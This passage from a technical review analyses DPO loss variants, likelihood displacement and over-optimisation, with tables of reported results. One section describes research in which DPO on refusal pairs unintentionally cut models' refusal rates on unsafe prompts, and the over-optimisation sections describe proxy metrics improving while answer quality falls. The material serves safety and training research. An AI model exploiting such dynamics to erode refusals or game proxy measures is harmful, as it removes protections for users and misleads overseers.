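DPO gives misranked pairs the most weight. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, argue for giving them less, citing the finding by Chen, Malladi and colleagues that DPO rarely corrects wrong rankings. Their loss is

−p^γ · log p, where p = σ(m)

The factor p^γ is close to 1 when the margin is large and positive and shrinks as the margin becomes more negative. Differentiating the loss gives a gradient weight of (1 − p) · p^γ · (1 + γ log p). The table uses γ = 0.05, the value in the paper's main experiments.

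| Reward margin | DPO weight | FocalPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

FocalPO's formula gives the highest weight to pairs with a margin of about −2.2, although Liu, Yu and colleagues say the weight is highest for margins close to zero. A pair at −3 still has about 15 times the weight of a pair at 3. FocalPO therefore still gives high weight to moderately misranked pairs and sharply reduces the weight of only the extreme ones. With 10% of labels flipped, margins would settle at about 2.5, compared with 2.2 for DPO, so FocalPO offers little protection against random label noise.

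The table below gives its results on two chat benchmarks.

| Model | Measure | DPO | SimPO | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 48.2% | 53.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 47.5% | 47.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 33.1% | 33.8% | 34.6% |
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 20.6% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
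| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 18.6% | 21.4% | 20.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard | 16.4% | 17.0% | 17.1% |

FocalPO beat DPO in all six comparisons, but most of the differences are small. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The Mistral result is also hard to attribute to FocalPO's weights. That run used β = 0.01, so a pair's log-probability gap must fall by 300 for its margin to reach −3. FocalPO changes DPO's weights by at most 13% for margins between −1 and 1.

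In a second experiment, stressing pairs the model ranked correctly did better than DPO, and stressing pairs it ranked incorrectly did worse. But the two versions were not equally strong. FocalPO's factor cuts the weight at a margin of −3 by about a quarter, whereas the opposing version, which multiplies the loss by 1 − p, cuts the weight at a margin of 3 by about 90%. The opposing version may have done worse because it gave little weight to pairs the model had already learned. The paper tests only two models and one main value of γ, and it doesn't test flipped labels.

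The motivation for FocalPO also confuses wrong rankings with wrong reward margins. Most of the wrong rankings that Chen, Malladi and colleagues counted came from the reference model, and the reward margins on those pairs rose during training. FocalPO's discount depends on the reward margin, so it barely affects those pairs.

This also explains how FocalPO and HyPO can both beat DPO. HyPO mainly strengthens updates on pairs where the margin is positive but the ranking is wrong, while FocalPO weakens updates on pairs where the policy has moved away from the label.

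Whether to discount those pairs depends on who is more often right. Suppose the implicit reward favours the better answer in a share a of pairs, a share ε of labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. When they disagree, the label is more likely to be the mistake if

a > 1 − ε

Discounting pairs where the model disagrees with the label makes sense when the model is more accurate than the labels. If the model is 75% accurate and 10% of labels are wrong, only a quarter of disagreements are label errors, so DPO's emphasis on misranked pairs makes sense. If the model is 95% accurate on an easy kind of pair and 20% of labels are wrong, label errors make up 83% of disagreements.

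PLC-DPO, a method from Cho and colleagues, compares each pair's margin with a running average and uses the result to split the pair's loss among three terms. One keeps the label, one reverses it, and one treats the pair as a tie by pulling the margin towards zero. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the full method beat DPO in 59.0% of comparisons, averaged over four benchmarks. Reducing the weight of uncertain pairs without reversing any labels beat DPO in 53.4%.

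Early margins contain little information, so PLC-DPO starts with ordinary DPO and applies corrections later, limiting their strength according to its confidence in them. Without the delay and the confidence limit, its win rate fell to 48.9%, slightly worse than DPO.

The margin is an imperfect detector of wrong labels even later in training. With 20% of labels corrupted, a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher reversal score than a randomly chosen unflipped pair 73% of the time. When Cho and colleagues corrupted only 5% of labels, the method still put 26.5% of its total weight on reversing labels. Some of that weight may reflect errors already in the data, but a pair can also receive it just because its margin is below average.

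An explicit reward model judged most of these comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead judged 200 AlpacaEval 2 answers from the 7B model, PLC-DPO beat DPO 56.8% of the time, almost the same as ROPO's 56.5%. The case for handling ties is somewhat stronger, because PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points as the researchers replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with exact ties.

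Discounting or reversing misranked pairs is riskiest when label errors are systematic. If most annotators favour long answers, the policy will learn to favour them too, and the pairs with negative margins will include those where a careful annotator chose the better, shorter answer. Reducing the weight of these pairs would weaken the influence of some of the few labels that could correct the bias.

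## When a required margin is added to the loss

DPO's gradient weight falls below one half as soon as a pair's margin m rises above zero. Several methods delay this by requiring the preferred answer to win by a target margin γ:

loss = −log σ(m − γ)

With a required margin γ in the loss, the gradient weight becomes σ(γ − m), where m is the implicit reward margin. This weight equals one half at m = γ. The policy ranks the earlier example pair correctly only once m reaches 2.0, and by then the pair's DPO weight has fallen to 0.119. With γ = 2 the weight is still 0.5, so the pair continues to have a strong effect on training when its ranking changes.

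| Reward margin m | Weight, γ = −2 | Weight, γ = 0 (DPO) | Weight, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.119 |

The right-hand column also shows the effect of setting γ too high. If the two answers are about equally good, a target of 2 keeps training the model to separate them, even though there may be no real difference. If one answer is clearly better, a target that is too low lets the weight shrink too early. A negative target, which can arise when an estimate favours the rejected answer, relaxes the requirement. This limits the damage if the label is wrong, but the model learns little from the pair if the label is right.

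A required margin γ also inflates the learned margins when labels conflict. If a share α of the labels on similar pairs favour one answer, the opposing gradients cancel at the margin m where α · σ(γ − m) = (1 − α) · σ(γ + m).

| Labels favouring the answer | Margin at balance, γ = 0 | Margin at balance, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 4.9 |

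The distortion is proportionally largest for near-ties, where a pair with a 55% preference has its margin roughly quadrupled. An exact tie keeps a margin of zero only if its labels are split evenly. If it has a single label, no opposing label offsets the push toward the preferred response.

DPO-RK, the method for training on ties, uses the same loss on clear pairs. In DPO-RK, the probability of a tie is 1 minus the sum σ(m − γ) + σ(−m − γ). Tied pairs in the data restrain the margins, but most target-margin methods have no such pairs.

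Liu and colleagues observe in the FocalPO paper that a fixed margin reduces the outsized weight on misranked pairs, but this is true only of relative weights. A target margin of 2 raises every weight, and it raises the smallest weights by the largest factor. As a result, a pair at m = −3 has 3.7 times the weight of a pair at m = 3, compared with 20 times under DPO.

### A constant target

SimPO uses the same γ for every pair. Its margin is β times the difference in average log-probability per token, so the weight reaches one half when that difference is γ/β. Meng and colleagues tuned γ by hand for each setup and list the need to do so as a limitation.

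| Setup | β | γ | Per-token gap at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |

The best γ for one Mistral setup was more than five times the best for the other, so a value that works in one run is a poor guide to the next. In the setup with the larger γ, removing the target margin lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 16.8%, erasing most of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO. In the other setup, where γ was already small, the win rate fell only from 32.1% to 30.9%.

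Raising γ increased SimPO's reward accuracy on held-out pairs, but the win rate first rose and then fell. Choosing γ by reward accuracy would therefore tend to set it too high.

Like IPO's single target, a constant γ can't suit every pair, and it doesn't protect against wrong labels. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident false statements by tuned models, notes that SimPO keeps pushing the model toward the preferred answer after that answer has become the likelier one, whether or not it is factually grounded. DPO doesn't account for factual accuracy either, but a target margin makes the push last longer.

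The same tension arises with models that judge answers. According to *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), a larger required margin tightens one part of the theoretical bound on ranking errors, but it also makes the training loss harder to reduce and may be unrealistic where people disagree.

One response is to let the target vary with the policy's own margin. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that most UltraFeedback pairs had margins near zero in a Mistral model trained with SimPO. Its method, γ-PO, sets lower targets for these pairs and higher targets for pairs with large margins. A penalty keeps the targets from spreading too far apart. With SimPO's reward, γ-PO raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.1% to 39.0%, but the raw win rate rose by only one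 point.

γ-PO relaxes its demand on a mislabelled pair if the policy already disagrees with the label. But it does the same for a correctly labelled pair that the policy has yet to learn, so its targets can reinforce the policy's existing mistakes.

Sun and colleagues also derive a link to label smoothing, in which low-margin pairs get softer labels. Their approximation requires the change in target to be much smaller than the margin, so it fails for margins near zero, where most pairs are. It also matches the values of the two losses rather than their gradients, so for a pair with a positive margin, a below-average target corresponds to negative smoothing, the opposite of what they describe. Matching gradients gives the direction they intended, since a lower target and a softer label both weaken the push to increase the margin.

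### Targets from score differences

If a dataset includes a score for each answer, the gap between the scores can set the target. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, call this method ODPO and use

γ = α · f(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

where f is an increasing function and α sets the strength. They justify the loss by adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each implicit reward. The probability that the preferred answer's noisy reward wins by more than γ is then exactly σ(m − γ).

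The main experiments use α = 1 and the logarithm for f, so the gradient weight simplifies to d / (d + e^m), where d is the score gap.

| Score gap d | Target, log d | Weight at m = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.86 |

Any gap below 1 gives a negative target, so ODPO requires a smaller margin than DPO does. In the film-review experiment, two reviews with the same sentiment could differ by at most 0.5, while a positive and a negative review differed by between 1 and 2. The targets therefore never exceeded 0.7, and ODPO's main effect may have been to reduce the influence of near-ties rather than to require larger margins for clear pairs.

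The logarithm also makes some score errors more harmful than others. Mistaking a gap of 0.01 for a gap of 1 gives a near-tie the same weight as under DPO. The reverse mistake almost removes a useful pair from training. Without the logarithm, overestimates matter more, because a gap of 6 becomes a required margin of 6.

Amini and colleagues compared how well the methods traded off reward against distance from the starting model. They trained GPT-2 Large on 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 pairs of film reviews. Of the runs that no other run beat on both measures, 100%, 66% and 100% used ODPO, respectively. In a test on reducing toxic text with GPT-Neo 2.7B, ODPO nearly halved toxicity with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came closer to ODPO's result.

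On film reviews, ODPO beat DPO overall with or without the logarithm in f. At a KL divergence of 0.4, however, ODPO reached a reward of about 0.8 with the logarithm and about 1 with the unscaled gap.

The result is weaker on summaries, where people supplied the scores. ODPO's summaries beat DPO's in 48% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. With 100 prompts per temperature, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%.

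None of these experiments used deliberately wrong scores. In the film-review test, the classifier that set the targets also defined what counted as a good review, so its scores were correct by construction.

### Targets from comparing preferences

People may find it easier to say which of two preferences is stronger than to put a number on either. DPO-PoP, short for "preferences over preferences", uses such judgements. If answer A beats B more clearly than C beats D, the margin between C and D becomes the target for A and B. Chittepu and colleagues use the loss

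−log σ( margin of stronger pair − clipped margin of weaker pair )

Clipping keeps the target between 0 and 10, because unlimited targets made training unstable. A slowly updated copy of the policy computes the target. The loss treats this target as a fixed number because otherwise training could lower the loss by making the weaker pair's margin negative. The policy is updated only on the stronger pair.

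Comparisons were chosen in two ways. The iterative version matches every preference with two weaker ones, so all preferences are trained on equally. The random version matches preferences at random, so stronger ones are trained on more often. A preference stronger than 90% of the others is the stronger one in about 90% of its comparisons, so it is trained on about nine times as often as one stronger than only 10%.

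The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3b trained on UltraFeedback. The correlations are between the implicit margins and the gaps in the dataset's scores. The win rates are against plain DPO, with a reward model as judge.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Win rate over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 0.294 | 0.300 | – |
| Constant target of 1 | 71.2% | 0.293 | 0.298 | 54.9% |
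| Score gap as target | 71.9% | 0.343 | 0.345 | 61.3% |
| Loss multiplied by score gap | 72.1% | 0.338 | 0.345 | 53.7% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 0.245 | 0.366 | 57.8% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 0.364 | 0.369 | 62.4% |

The iterative version, which learned its margins, was 8 points more accurate than the version with direct access to the scores. With the 8-billion-parameter model, their accuracies were 82% and 70%. The iterative version gained accuracy on weak preferences but lost some on strong ones, where the random version did better.

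Accuracy counts a near-tie and an obvious preference equally, so the iterative version's trade-off raises accuracy even if many of the near-ties have arbitrary labels. The random version had the highest win rate, but its lead over using the score gap directly was about one point, within the reported uncertainty. On AlpacaEval 2, the random version's length-controlled win rate was 14.2%, compared with 12.4% for the score gap and 11.7% for DPO.

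When a comparison in DPO-PoP is wrong, the weaker preference trains with a target that is too large, possibly as high as 10, and the stronger one gets no update from that comparison. Clipping prevents negative targets, so DPO-PoP never requires a smaller margin than DPO, even when the policy's ranking of the weaker pair contradicts its label.

Chittepu and colleagues tested this by flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the comparisons. Both versions' correlations and win rates fell as noise increased, but the iterative version's accuracy rose slightly, even at 50%, where the comparisons contain no information about which preference is stronger. Its 8-point lead therefore doesn't show that the margins were well estimated. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the lead comes from the sampling, which over-represents weak preferences. Training on every preference equally can't fully explain it, since plain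 DPO does that too.

In a second test, comparisons between preferences of similar strength were more likely to flip. Accuracy and win rates stayed level or rose slightly as the noise increased, which Chittepu and colleagues interpret as robustness. At the highest noise setting, though, a comparison was correct only 56% of the time even when the two score gaps differed by 4 points. Stable results with almost random comparisons may instead mean that the comparisons contributed little in this test. The random version's win rates of 56–59% were also below the 62.4% in the main experiment.

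In a more natural test, GPT-4.1 made the comparisons for 5,000 preferences. Its choices agreed with the order of the score gaps 75.4% of the time. The random version beat DPO 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for score-gap targets. Its reward accuracy was about 63%, no better than DPO's. Imperfect comparisons can apparently still help a model write better answers.

The largest reported gain is harder to interpret because it involved more training. With 7,500 preferences, the random version's win rate reached 77%, compared with 60% for score-gap targets, but this took at least four comparisons per preference and therefore many more training steps. With one comparison per preference, its win rate was 57%. On the full dataset, a second training pass didn't bring any of the baselines up to DPO-PoP's win rate, but Chittepu and colleagues don't report that check for the 7,500-preference dataset.

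### Reweighting pairs instead

Margin Adaptive DPO also estimates how strong each preference is, but it doesn't subtract a target. The factor by which Rho multiplies a pair's DPO loss depends on an explicit reward model's margin h:

w = σ(c · h) / σ(h)

The coefficient c is above 1 when h is within a threshold τ of zero and below 1 when h is farther away. The pair's weight is then w · σ(−m), which still shrinks at the usual rate as m grows.

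For close pairs, the ideal policy's margin is c times the true margin. With c = 4, a true margin of 0.5 (62% agreement) becomes 2 (88% agreement). This is nearly the opposite of ODPO and γ-PO, which require smaller margins for close pairs.

The multiplier reveals a second effect. The table gives its value when c is 4.

| Reward model's margin h | Multiplier w |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.003 |
| −0.5 | 0.32 |
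| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.13 |

The multiplier never exceeds about 1.42, but it is close to zero for pairs whose label the reward model moderately disputes. In Rho's ablation, the version that changed only the weights of close pairs beat the untuned model by 80 to 83 percentage points (wins minus losses), compared with 42 to 45 for DPO. Rho attributes the gain to amplifying subtle preferences. Discarding disputed labels may have contributed as much, and the ablation doesn't separate the two effects. The reward model had trained on the same pairs, so it probably disputed fewer labels than an independent model would have.

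A moderate error in the reward model's sign is therefore harmful, because a correctly labelled pair nearly drops out of training. If the reward model confuses a near-tie with a clear preference, the pair only loses its amplification. When h is −τ or lower, Rho sets w to 1, which restores ordinary DPO.

Rho proves that errors in the reward model change the loss by a bounded amount. One term in the bound doesn't shrink with more data, and a small change in the loss doesn't guarantee an equally good policy.

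Rho's experiment with corrupted data is narrower and measures stability, not the quality of the answers. Rho inverted the labels on 30% of the training pairs, choosing pairs with large estimated margins, and turned off the usual limits on gradient size. Without the rule that sets w to 1, gradients grew by orders of magnitude, while the full method's gradients stayed close to DPO's. The labels were wrong in this test, but the reward model was presumably right. There is no corresponding test with a deliberately poor reward model.

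## When the margin grows but the model's answers get worse

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities. If the rejected answer's log-probability falls faster than the preferred answer's, the margin grows even though both answers are becoming less likely. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so other answers must become more likely, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones.

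Suppose the right answer to a prompt is "No", and DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never".

| Answer | Probability before DPO | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 60% | 20% |
| "Never" (rejected) | 30% | 0.1% |
| "Yes" | 5% | 75% |
| Anything else | 5% | 4.9% |

The preferred answer's log-probability fell by 1.1 and the rejected answer's by 5.7. At β = 0.1, the margin grew from 0 to 0.46 and the loss dropped from 0.69 to 0.49. The policy also ranks the pair correctly, favoring the preferred answer by 200 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The pair counts as a success under both kinds of accuracy, but the model now usually gives the wrong answer.

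### When the preferred answer loses probability

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive the condition for this. Let u be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and v the gradient of the rejected answer's. If a pair trains alone with DPO, in very small steps,

rate of change of log π(preferred) = β · σ(−m) · (‖u‖² − ⟨u, v⟩)

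The first term in the brackets comes from pushing the preferred answer up, and the second is a side effect of pushing the rejected answer down. The preferred answer loses probability when ⟨u, v⟩ is larger than ‖u‖², which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and v to be longer than u. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, for example, v must be more than 1.25 times as long as u. The gradient weight σ(−m) multiplies both terms, so the margin affects how fast the preferred answer's probability changes but not whether it rises or falls.

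An answer's gradient tends to get larger as the answer becomes less likely, so lowering the rejected answer's probability can strengthen the side effect over time. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that, in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the preferred answer's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. The growing side effect may explain this pattern.

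### Where the probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the effect likelihood displacement and defines it as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred answers while the loss also falls. The displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They showed that one prompt and one-token answers are enough to cause it. They fine-tuned three models to say whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

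| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred answer's probability | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |

The largest drop, in the last row, did little harm because the probability went to the same word with different capitalization or spacing. The size of a drop is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does. The opposite meanings appeared when the two answers in the pair were similar.

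Training can widen the margin between two answers while making an opposite answer more likely. A language model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its hidden representation with that token's vector. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden representation in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose these vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). Moving the representation by the difference, (1, −1), changes the score of "Yes" by +1, "No" by −1 and "Never" by −3. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both because the subtraction removes much of the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share. Training also updates the token vectors, which pushes "No" back up, so the result depends on which effect is stronger.

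For longer answers, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S₊ be the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and S₋ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = ⟨S₊, S₋⟩ − ‖S₊‖²

This has the same form as the condition for the preferred answer to lose probability, but with summed representations in place of gradients. It takes much less compute because it needs no training step.

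To test the CHES score, the researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs taken from five points in the CHES ranking. The preferred answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and they became more likely in the lowest-scoring sets. Neither the number of edits separating the two answers nor the similarity of their final representations predicted the drops in probability. However, pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected answer, so length may explain part of the score's success.

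### Training on refusals

The same team then tested whether displacement could make a model less safe. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. They always labelled a refusal as better than a non-refusal. When both answers were refusals or neither was, they used a reward model to pick the winner.

DPO nonetheless made both models refuse less often. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts.

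For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, and some of the probability that the refusals lost went to answers that complied. Removing these pairs would not have kept the refusal rate from falling, because training only on pairs of non-refusals also lowered it.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop in refusal rates. Adding a loss term for supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the preferred answer's probability, also prevented it, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more. Refusal rates still fell when training used more than about 15% of the pairs.

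This dataset was unusually prone to the problem because the models already refused most of the prompts and so produced many pairs of near-identical responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

### Later attempts to prevent displacement

The remedies that worked on refusals have since had mixed results. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that adding a supervised fine-tuning term largely prevented preferred answers from losing probability. Filtering did less well on general chat data. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), models trained on UltraFeedback had a length-controlled win rate of 8.1% when CHES filtering kept 90% of the pairs and 6.2% when it kept half. Filtering also removes useful training data, which matters more when few of the pairs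 are harmful.

Chen, Wu and colleagues instead use reward calibration, which rescales each update so that the ratio of the weight on the preferred answer's gradient to the weight on the rejected answer's is ‖v‖/‖u‖. The preferred answer's log-probability then changes at a rate proportional to 1 minus the cosine similarity of the gradients, so it never falls. This guarantee applies to training on a single pair in isolation, and the implementation uses running averages, so it holds only approximately in practice.

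The largest reported gain was for Mistral 7B, whose average score on six benchmarks rose from 24.3% with ordinary DPO to 36.4% with calibration. But the ordinary run had gone badly wrong, scoring 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which most of the other methods scored about 61%. Another uncalibrated method had exactly the same scores on ARC and two other benchmarks, which suggests that both models had collapsed into the same useless behaviour on those tests. On Qwen2.5 7B, where DPO worked normally, calibration raised the average by only half a point.

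In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes. Of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in every later pass. The table gives win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4. SquaredPO is the paper's own method, and χPO is an earlier loss designed to limit over-optimisation.

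| Passes over the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO divides each answer's implicit reward by the ratio π/π_ref, so the reward becomes very negative once an answer has lost nearly all of its original probability. This discourages large falls in the preferred answer's probability, but it also means that a small change to the model can make the loss very small. Lowering the rejected answer's log-probability by 5 removes over 99% of its probability, but in a long answer this takes only a small change per token. At β = 0.01, this drop produces a margin of 0.05 in DPO and 7.4 in SquaredPO, which reduces SquaredPO's gradient weight to below 0.001. SquaredPO may therefore avoid damage mainly because its updates become very small early in training, which would also explain why its summaries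 were hardly better than the starting model's. A comparison with DPO at a larger β would test this.

There is little evidence so far that preventing displacement improves ordinary performance. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on school maths problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DPOP, which penalises falls in the preferred answer's probability, scored 53.6%, against 49.8% for DPO. Cal-DPO, which has a similar aim, scored 52.2%. Neither gain was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, although with only five runs per method the study could easily have missed a real difference. Weakening the push against rejected answers may also hurt generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this push may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

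### Ranking accuracy and win rate

A policy can also get better at ranking pairs while its own answers get worse. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured both while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO for one pass over HH-RLHF. At each checkpoint, GPT-4 compared 500 of the policy's answers with the reference model's.

Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the policy's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling while win rate dropped, so stopping at the lowest test loss would have meant training past the best win rate.

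They then varied the influence of the reference model by multiplying its log-ratio by a factor γ:

loss = −log σ( β · [policy's log-probability gap − γ · reference log-ratio] )

Ordinary DPO has γ = 1, and γ = 0 removes the reference model. Across nine models trained with γ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when γ was 1.25 or more, but not reliably below that.

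Chen, Malladi and colleagues suggest that pushing the margin too hard, far from the reference model, damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. The γ experiment fits this idea, but raising γ also shifts training away from pairs the reference model misranks and towards those it already ranks correctly, which could affect the win rate by itself. In the earlier example of a misranked pair, where the reference log-ratio is −20 and β is 0.1, the starting gradient weight falls from 0.88 at γ = 0 to 0.5 at γ = 1 and 0.12 at γ = 2. Both experiments also used a single model and dataset.

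### Over-optimisation

In RLHF, a policy trained too hard against a reward model eventually gets worse by the standard the reward model was meant to capture. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using one reward model as the true standard and training others to imitate it. A similar pattern appears in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

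Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each method. SLiC's loss becomes zero once the margin is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset.

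As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most runs peaked after only a quarter of an epoch. The 1B model got worse soonest. IPO kept the KL divergence lower than DPO and SLiC did, and with the 6.9B model it showed little or no decline.

The team fitted these curves with a formula from the RLHF work:

win rate = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

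The constants a and b differ between setups, and the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). A quadratic in d fit about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence for the hump shape than for this particular formula.

For a given model size, neither reward accuracy nor the loss was clearly related to the win rate. As preferred answers became less probable, win rates rose at first and fell only after the drop in probability had become large. Some drop in probability is expected, because the reference model has usually trained on the preferred answers and already gives them a high probability, which most changes to the policy will reduce.

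Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues argue that the DPO loss leaves too much of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and the reference model assigns A and B equal probability. The data contain one preference for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is then lowest whenever the policy also gives A and B equal probability. A policy that generates A and B half the time each therefore has the same loss as one that almost always generates C, which appears in no comparison. In RLHF, the KL penalty would discourage a large shift to C because it covers the answers that the policy generates.

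*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) instead attributes over-optimisation in DPO to ordinary overfitting to the training data. Overfitting may explain Pipano and colleagues' later passes, but it doesn't fit the other results well. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw declines before the model had trained on any pair twice, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues saw one while test loss was still improving.

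More recent work has found the problem hard to remove. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tested several regularised variants on summaries at β = 0.01. All the earlier variants except χPO still over-optimised. The paper's importance-sampling method avoided the decline and kept the KL divergence much lower.

Test loss can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), checkpoints with higher test loss had better win rates, so early stopping based on test loss would have selected a worse model.

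### Which measurements reveal each problem

A developer can find an ordinary ranking error from the log-probabilities of the two known texts. The harm from displacement and over-optimisation appears in answers that the dataset may not contain. The policy's limited capacity is a separate cause, and it can make the best answer less likely even with perfect data.

| Problem | Typical reward margin | Measurement that reveals it |
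|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward disagrees with the label | Negative | Reward accuracy |
| Wrong ranking inherited from the reference model | Positive | The policy's log-probabilities for both answers |
| Likelihood displacement | Positive and growing | The preferred answer's log-probability, tracked separately |
| Harmful displacement | Positive and growing | Sampled answers, such as the refusal rate on unsafe prompts |
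| Over-optimisation | Positive and growing | Win rates at several checkpoints, alongside KL divergence on sampled answers |

The preferred answer's implicit reward is the easiest warning sign to track, since a negative value means the answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. But it can't distinguish benign from harmful displacement. KL divergence has a similar limit, because the divergence at which win rates peak varies with the model and the loss. Developers therefore need to sample answers during training and judge them.

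Sampling also catches problems unrelated to preferences. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO run that converged normally but made the model less accurate on benchmarks. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and the same recipe had not lowered accuracy in an ordinary model. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks, because they had configured these for the higher learning rates used earlier in training. When they switched the mechanisms off, DPO improved the model's answers and preserved its reasoning.

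## Using the implicit reward to label and select new training data

Developers often turn a policy's own answers into new preference pairs, and must then decide which answer in each pair is better. If the policy was trained with DPO, they can use its implicit reward to decide, but a wrong margin then becomes a wrong label. Training on that label reinforces the mistake, whereas training on labels from people or another model can correct it.

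### How iterative DPO repeats an error

Iterative DPO is a loop:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with an explicit reward model, a language model acting as judge, or the policy's implicit reward.
3. Label the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
4. Train on these pairs with DPO, often using the current policy as the new reference model.
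5. Repeat with the updated policy.

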